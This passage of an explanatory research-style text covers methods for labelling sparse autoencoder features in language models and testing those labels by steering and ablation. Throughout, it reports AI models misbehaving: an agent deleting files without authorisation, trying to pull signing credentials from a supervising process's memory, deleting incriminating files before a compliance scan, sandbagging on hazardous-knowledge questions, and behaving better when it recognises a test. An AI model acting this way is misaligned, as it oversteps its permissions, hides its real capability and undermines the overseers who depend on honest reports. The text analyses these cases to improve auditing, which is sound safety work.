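VocabProj uses only the model's weights. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies this matrix *W*ᵤ directly to the feature's decoder direction **v**, after the model's usual rescaling:

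$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The calculation takes one matrix multiplication and no corpus, but it skips every layer between the SAE and the end of the model, so it misses whatever those layers do with the direction. TokenChange includes those layers by running the model on 32 random passages, forcing the feature to a high value and recording which tokens' scores change most on average.

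In one of their examples, a feature fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and it promotes the concept of war. A label based on snippets would mention competition, and one based on outputs would mention war. Only the two together suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An auditor who saw only "war" could be as badly misled as one who sees "deception" on feature 7,301.

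Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each label described a feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model used each label to write sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one while amplifying the labelled feature and two while amplifying random features, and a judge chose the set that fitted the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 SAEs, the judge chose correctly for 49% of the labels from snippets, 57% from VocabProj and 55% from TokenChange. The labels from snippets did better on the input test. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

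TokenChange's output-side advantage is expected, since its evidence and its test both come from amplifying the feature. The modest size of the gap is more informative, because even labels written from outputs were often not enough to identify the text their feature had produced.

GPT-4o mini both turned the token lists into phrases and judged the steered text. Because it wrote the phrases for every method, its habits probably don't explain the difference between the methods. Those habits could still affect the wording, and the judge shares them because it is the same model.

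### Reading the weights without an explainer

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither an explainer nor a corpus. They compare a feature's encoder and decoder weights separately with the weights of the surrounding model. They match the encoder against the model's input embeddings to find the tokens that tend to activate the feature, and the decoder against the unembedding matrix, as in VocabProj, to find the tokens the feature promotes. They also match the decoder against the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from one token to another. This shows whether the feature changes which other tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it.

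A program then checks whether a feature's top ten tokens are similar in spelling, whether they are similar in the model's own representation, and whether the feature's influence is concentrated on few tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, an average of 24% to 26% of features passed all three checks on the output side. This share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection, so it does not measure how many features have a meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers passed on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. The pattern was reversed on the input side. It may therefore be easy to describe what activates an early feature even when its decoder points to no recognisable words.

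Ablations supported these readings. Liu and Deng zeroed features that had passed, each on the text that activated it most, and compared the effect with zeroing another feature of similar size at the same token. Zeroing the feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Features singled out for their effect on attention also changed it much more than matched features did, typically at least 43 times as much for features that affect a token's query.

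A feature may affect a model's output without promoting any particular word. For example, a feature might fire at the start of a status report and make the model attend to the test log. Ablating it might produce a false report because the model no longer attends to the log. An explainer given only the openings of status reports might label the feature "progress updates", which is accurate but omits its effect on attention.

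Liu and Deng's program decided which token lists were coherent. They used a language model only to check those decisions, and the two agreed well. But somebody still has to name the lists. The top tokens of one Gemma feature include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so a reader could call it "trust" or "distrust". Only one of those names would alarm an auditor, and nothing in the weights supports one over the other.

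Lists of promoted tokens also favour features that make a model use certain words. A feature whose decoder promotes "secret", "hidden" and "covert" would make the model more likely to write about secrecy, but a model that is concealing something from a user would be expected to avoid those words in particular.

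## Testing a label by steering and ablation

Changing a feature while the model runs gets around this problem, because an auditor can look at what the model does with its tools and ignore which words the decoder promotes. One common method holds the feature's activation at a chosen value, *α*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, change one feature, rebuild the activations from the SAE, then add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result simplifies to

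$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's ordinary activation and $d_i$ is its decoder column. Setting *α* to zero gives ablation, which has no effect on tokens where the feature is silent. Another method adds a fixed amount at every token:

$$x' = x + s\,N\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

*N* is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, so a strength *s* of 0.1 moves the activations by a tenth of their average length. A strength of −0.1 moves them equally far the other way, even on tokens where the feature is inactive. Negative steering is therefore a different intervention from ablation, and can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

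### What to settle before steering

Almost any change in behaviour will seem to fit a label after the fact, so the auditor should write down the label's prediction first. The procedure then has six steps:

1. State what the label predicts, and what a plainer label would predict.
2. Choose the steering strengths on one set of prompts and run the test on another.
3. Steer in both directions, at several strengths.
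4. Repeat with random features and with unrelated ones, at the same size.
5. Record how often the output breaks down at each strength.
6. Repeat the whole test in other contexts.

Suppose the auditor steers feature 7,301 in the coding agent whose log shows two failed tests. If the label "deception" is correct, raising the feature should produce more false reports and lowering it should produce fewer. If "denials in dialogue" is correct, raising the feature should produce more sentences like "I never touched that file" without changing the share of false reports. Both labels will pass if the auditor checks only whether the output becomes more evasive.

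Steering with random features shows what any push of the same size would do. Ten random features are rather few, because a labelled feature no different from the rest would still have the largest effect of the eleven about 9% of the time. Getting this below 5% takes at least twenty. Ablation needs a different control, because most random features are inactive on any given token and removing them does nothing. A fairer control is to ablate other features that fire about as strongly on the same tokens, as Liu and Deng did.

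Broken output can also distort the result. Suppose strong steering turns 40 of 100 runs into gibberish, and 12 of the other 60 contain a false report. The false-report rate is 20% among readable runs and 12% among all runs. If the model would have admitted the failures in most of the 40 lost runs, discarding them is alone enough to raise the rate. Auditors should publish both figures.

### Calm vectors and destructive commands

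Anthropic's experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview show why the prediction should come first. The researchers collected internal sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in which the model had taken a destructive action without authorisation, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. They cut each transcript just before that action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

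They tried a large panel of directions, including SAE features and vectors for emotions and character traits. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Steering towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

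From the vectors' names alone, most people would probably have expected paranoia to cause more damage than calm. Anthropic calls the emotion results "somewhat unexpected" and suggests a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when their mood is low. On this account, positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think. A similar explanation could have fit the opposite result, with paranoia making the model lash out. But the deliberation figures support Anthropic's account, since the model wrote more of its reasoning before acting in the conditions where it did less damage.

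The system card doesn't mention random vectors in this experiment. But general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results, because some vectors increased destructive actions and others reduced them.

In runs without steering, the researchers also found that positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation in similar transcripts, while negative and careful ones were less active. This matches the steering results, which makes it less likely that steering had produced an effect that doesn't occur naturally.

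None of the three groups consists of SAE features, although the panel included some SAE features that researchers had chosen for their labels. The experiment is good evidence that steering can reveal causes of behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether SAE labels identify those causes.

### An unsafe-code feature that stops the unsafe action

Another experiment centered on an SAE feature. A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit, a code change that carries a cryptographic signature. When the model reported that the environment lacked the credentials for signing, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then looked through the environment of the process supervising it, searched the filesystem, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract the credentials from the supervising process's memory.

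A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired at intervals and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory. The simplest reading of the label is that the feature promotes unsafe actions. If so, amplifying it should make the search more persistent, and reducing it should make the search rarer.

Reducing the feature made the search rarer. The model no longer considered inspecting the supervisor and worked on the task by ordinary means. But amplifying the feature also suppressed the search. The model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue, at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

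Anthropic found similar results with other features tied to overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions. It proposes that such features both represent the action, which makes the idea more available to the model, and carry a negative connotation. On this account, the idea has the stronger effect at low steering strength, but the connotation triggers refusal at high strength. The system card also mentions, without giving data, some other settings where moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour before further amplification led to refusal.

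The numbers in the table are invented to show how two such effects combine. The model searches only if it considers searching and then doesn't refuse, so the last column is the share of cases in which it considers searching times the share of those cases in which it goes ahead.

| Steering | Considers the search | Refuses after considering it | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly down | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
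| None | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Slightly up | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly up | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

An auditor who tried only the strongest amplification would conclude that the feature prevents credential theft, while one who only reduced it would conclude that the feature causes theft. Someone who counted only searches, not refusals, at both extremes might conclude that any disturbance stops the behaviour. The label "unsafe and risky code" is consistent with all three conclusions. When the feature fires during misconduct, it may be both promoting and inhibiting that behaviour.

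The evidence for the negative connotation is suggestive. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Their cosine similarity to the feature was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so 0.13 is unlikely to be chance, but a vector with that similarity accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The ten vectors probably also resemble one another, so they aren't ten independent results.

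A more direct test would amplify an equally unpleasant feature unrelated to code, such as one for rotting food. If refusals rose as much, the cause would be general aversion, and the words "risky code" would explain little of the effect. The published curve also comes from a single transcript, so the evidence that it applies more widely is Anthropic's report that it saw the pattern elsewhere.

Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and found no clear correlation between those effects and changes in how active the features were. A steering result from an early version of a model may therefore not hold for the released version, even if the feature keeps its label.

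### Features for fiction, suspicion and tests

The most systematic steering experiments in system cards target evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, suppressing that recognition should make its behaviour worse.

In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers suppressed ten labelled SAE features, one at a time, by steering against their directions. The labels included "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". None of them mentions AI evaluations, so the researchers had to judge for themselves that these features might support evaluation awareness. They also suppressed four contrastive vectors, each made by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another, such as a fictional scenario and a real one.

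The unsteered model took no misaligned actions in any of three tests. The table shows how often it said it was being tested, and how often it took misaligned actions under steering.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | A few percent at most |
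| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% |

Steering with ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misaligned actions on the 100 scenarios. If each feature ran on every scenario, that is about 1,000 runs, so a rate of 8% for a labelled feature is far higher than steering with a random feature of that size would cause. A rate of 1% is only one transcript, which is weak evidence. The control also covers only the SAE features, because the researchers did not match the sizes of the contrastive vectors. They chose the steering strengths to get the largest visible effect without much damage, so the highest rates are best read as what the features can do under favourable conditions. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

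The random features make general damage an unlikely cause, but they can't show that the labelled features work through evaluation awareness. A feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect a suspicious request. Suppressing it could then lead to misconduct without changing evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers a version of this objection, in which a vector combines evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically. It thinks this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the snippets for the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics. For the features, this reply depends on a reader's interpretation of the snippets, which the steering was supposed to check.

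A better check would be to steer the model in situations that don't look like tests. If the feature works through test awareness, suppressing it there should have little effect. The financial scenarios come closest to this, since the model rarely mentioned a test in them. Steering didn't lead to misconduct in those scenarios, but the model may have been very unlikely to commit financial crimes in any condition.

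The researchers also asked whether these features matter at their natural strength. They drew 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and tested whether four of the features could be used to distinguish aligned responses from misaligned ones. Among responses that didn't mention a test, this worked slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features account for a small but nonzero part of the variation. This check is a useful addition to any steering test, because a feature can have a large effect when steered strongly and almost none at its natural strength.

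Anthropic's 2026 experiments used contrastive vectors instead of SAE features, so they test the concept of evaluation awareness rather than a label. The controls came from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users' harmful requests. The average deception score rose slightly, but Anthropic traced this to marginal changes in the grader's ratings. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

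The controls were less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.8. Suppressing awareness increased deception, omissions and cooperation with misuse. The control vectors also made behaviour worse, though by less. Anthropic reports that steering at this strength measurably reduced output quality for every direction. One control damaged the output so badly that the researchers left it out of their quality comparison.

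In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but ignored it or left it out of its answer. Anthropic tentatively takes this as a sign that evaluation awareness makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. Damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a model whose answers no longer follow from its reasoning will leave things out regardless of evaluation awareness. Subtracting the average effect of the controls gives a more cautious estimate, although some directions may damage the model more than others.

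### Recovered answers and lucky guesses

A steering test needs a baseline even when it measures answer accuracy, which no judge has to interpret. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* shows this in a small study of Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It got 58.6% right under a neutral prompt and 15.6% when told to get as many wrong as possible.

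The researchers then tried to undo the sandbagging by steering with 15 features from Goodfire's SAE. Five had labels related to deception or testing, five to expertise or accuracy, and five to unrelated subjects such as pirates and glass. They defined recovery as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

The table converts their best results back into accuracy.

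| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", reduced | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", reduced | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions", amplified | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| A sentence telling the model that it is deployed and not being evaluated | 83.3% | 51.4% |

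The second label describes sandbagging almost exactly, and reducing that feature had the predicted effect. But reducing an unrelated feature had a slightly larger effect, and reducing another had nearly as large an effect. The top two effects differ by about seven questions in a thousand.

The questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%. The sandbagging model scored below that because it was avoiding answers it could identify as correct. If steering only disrupts the avoidance and leaves the model choosing at random, accuracy rises to about 25%, and the formula gives a recovery of 22%. All three steering results are close to that level, so they may not involve any recovered knowledge. The researchers suspect that steering might only be adding targeted noise. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a paper from the same project, concludes that steering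 with such features can "partially uncover sandbagging". That conclusion would need evidence that steering with a labelled feature raises accuracy well above 25%, and by more than steering with unrelated features does.

The added sentence did far better than any feature. The researchers don't expect the sentence to work on a model that sandbags competently, since such a model could ignore it or treat it as more evidence of a test. Another forum post, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, reports a negative result from steering evaluation awareness without an SAE in an 8-billion-parameter model, but says the steering may have been too weak.

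Steering may also seem to have a weak effect because the model corrects itself partway through. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes breaks off a steered answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the original task while the steering continues. Smaller models rarely do this. The sandbagging study allowed only a single letter in parentheses as an answer, which left no room for a visible restart. In a long agent transcript, though, a feature could change the model's behaviour before the model corrects it, so auditors should record early and late behaviour separately.

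### Conflicting evidence on reliability

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main experiments of Templeton and colleagues with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They count a feature as interpretable only if it responds reliably to a concept in the input and changing it changes that concept in the output. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. Features for similar themes were also hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often too unreliable for safety work.

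*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) examined a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes fairly well between names the model knows and names it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering the feature should have helped the model refuse when it didn't know the answer, but it didn't change how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. The feature therefore tracks the distinction without controlling the related behaviour, at least when changed alone.

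Ablating 200 features at once did have an effect, much larger than that of ablating 200 random features. Vicentino then had Claude check the answers. On names the model knew, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero, so the model was inventing more answers. If the rest were refusals, these fell from 30% to 23%, which someone counting only refusals could mistake for an improvement. The intervention passed the random-feature control, but it did not have the effect the researcher was looking for.

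Jørgensen and Hansen are more positive. They were responding to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAEs steered models worse than simple alternatives such as prompting. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B without an explainer, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted well whether the post had that tag. They kept up to the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. They chose each feature's steering strength separately, using different instructions from those used for the final score.

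On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting overall. A language-model judge usually found the labelled topic nearly as often in the steered text as in text from a model told to include it. The pipeline also filtered features by their estimated effect on the output, but removing this filter made little difference. Matching features to tags by activation alone was enough to find features with the expected effect.

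| Study | What the features represent | Result of steering or ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ronge and colleagues | Concepts such as coffee | Works, but depends on layer, strength and context |
| Vicentino | Whether the model knows a name | No effect from one feature, and invented answers from 200 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Topics of forum posts | Effects mostly match the labels |

These results are compatible, because if each feature needs its own strength, as Jørgensen and Hansen assumed, using one setting for all features will make steering look unreliable. Their success is evidence against general pessimism about labels, but topic labels are the easiest kind to confirm. A baseball feature only has to make the model write about baseball, which a decoder can do by promoting words like "pitcher". A concealment feature would have to change what the model does with what it knows, which is closer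 to the behaviour Vicentino tested. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

### When the outcome is another text

Steering can make a model write about a concept without changing what it does. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. Ronge and colleagues recount that the model advised walking, and that with a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its highest activation, it still advised walking but added a bridge ("Walk across the bridge").

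Amplifying a feature labeled "deception" could add words that a judge mistakes for deception. Suppose amplifying feature 7,301 makes the coding agent mention that it "quietly" fixed a file or "hid" a variable from another module. A language-model judge checking for deception might flag those phrases even when the agent reports the test results correctly. Suppose also that steering raises the share of transcripts the judge flags from 10% to 35%, while the share with false reports, according to the test logs, rises only from 10% to 12%. The judge's figures would then overstate the effect of steering as 25 percentage points instead of 2.

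A judge can also underestimate the effect of steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently in tests. Steering it with a direction for recognising the situation changed its behaviour without a proportional increase in mentions of being tested, so a judge who relied on such mentions would have missed much of the change.

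Auditors can avoid many of these problems by counting executed commands, changed files or correct answers. In the credential search, a language model judged whether Mythos Preview was still looking for credentials, but a program could have counted commands that searched for tokens or read another process's memory. If auditors need a judge, they could show it the commands and their results without the model's prose.

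Actions can also be ambiguous. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant at a company that had been leaking training material to students. A compliance scan was due, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused. When a contrastive vector for being tested was suppressed, the model carried out its routine tasks and then issued commands to delete the incriminating files.

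Researchers can check for those commands without a judge. But the model didn't reason about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual for misconduct in such scenarios. Steering may have made it take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. Researchers could distinguish these explanations from a cover-up by adding harmless files that are just as easy to delete. If the model then deleted everything, it wouldn't be covering anything up, but if it deleted only the incriminating files, it would at least be responding to their contents.

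### From a causal role to a goal

If steering or ablating a labelled feature changes the predicted action in the predicted direction, by more than the controls do and without breaking the output, the feature has a causal role in that behaviour. This conclusion applies only to the contexts and strengths that the auditor tried. An ablation that doesn't change the behaviour is hard to interpret, because other features may have the same role or another part of the model may have taken over.

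Saying that a feature represents a goal also implies that the model will pursue the same outcome by different means when circumstances change, and will stop when it has the outcome or no longer needs it. A feature can affect one of those means without representing the outcome. Suppose an auditor amplifies a feature labelled "credential theft" in four versions of the signed-commit task. The table gives the expected results if the feature only encourages reading memory, and if it represents the goal of getting the commit signed.

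| Version of the task | Encourages reading memory | Aim of getting the commit signed |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials are in another process's memory | More memory searches | More memory searches |
| They are only in a configuration file | No more progress towards signing | More file searches |
| The user will supply them if asked | No increase in asking | More requests to the user |
| The commit needs no signature | Possibly more memory searches | No searches |

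The first version most resembles an ordinary steering experiment, but it can't separate the two explanations. The second and third test whether the model finds another way to reach the same goal, and the fourth tests whether the behaviour disappears when the reason for it is removed. The third may be the most informative, because asking the user looks nothing like theft. If amplifying the feature makes the model ask more often, "credential theft" is a poor label for the feature, even if it describes the original transcript well.

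Mythos Preview's search went through several routes before it reached the supervisor's memory. This is some evidence that the model was pursuing an outcome, although anyone reading the transcript could see it. In the steering experiment, reducing the "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped the search, but the model continued the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to affect which methods the model considers acceptable or thinks of at all, and the aim of completing the task appears to lie elsewhere in the model.

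Features that fired when the model persisted after a failure, switched to a fallback method or made partial progress are more plausible candidates. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk, but reports no steering of these features. Amplifying the persistence feature would be a natural next experiment. If the model then tried more approaches on every task, the feature would represent general persistence and wouldn't show what the model was trying to achieve.
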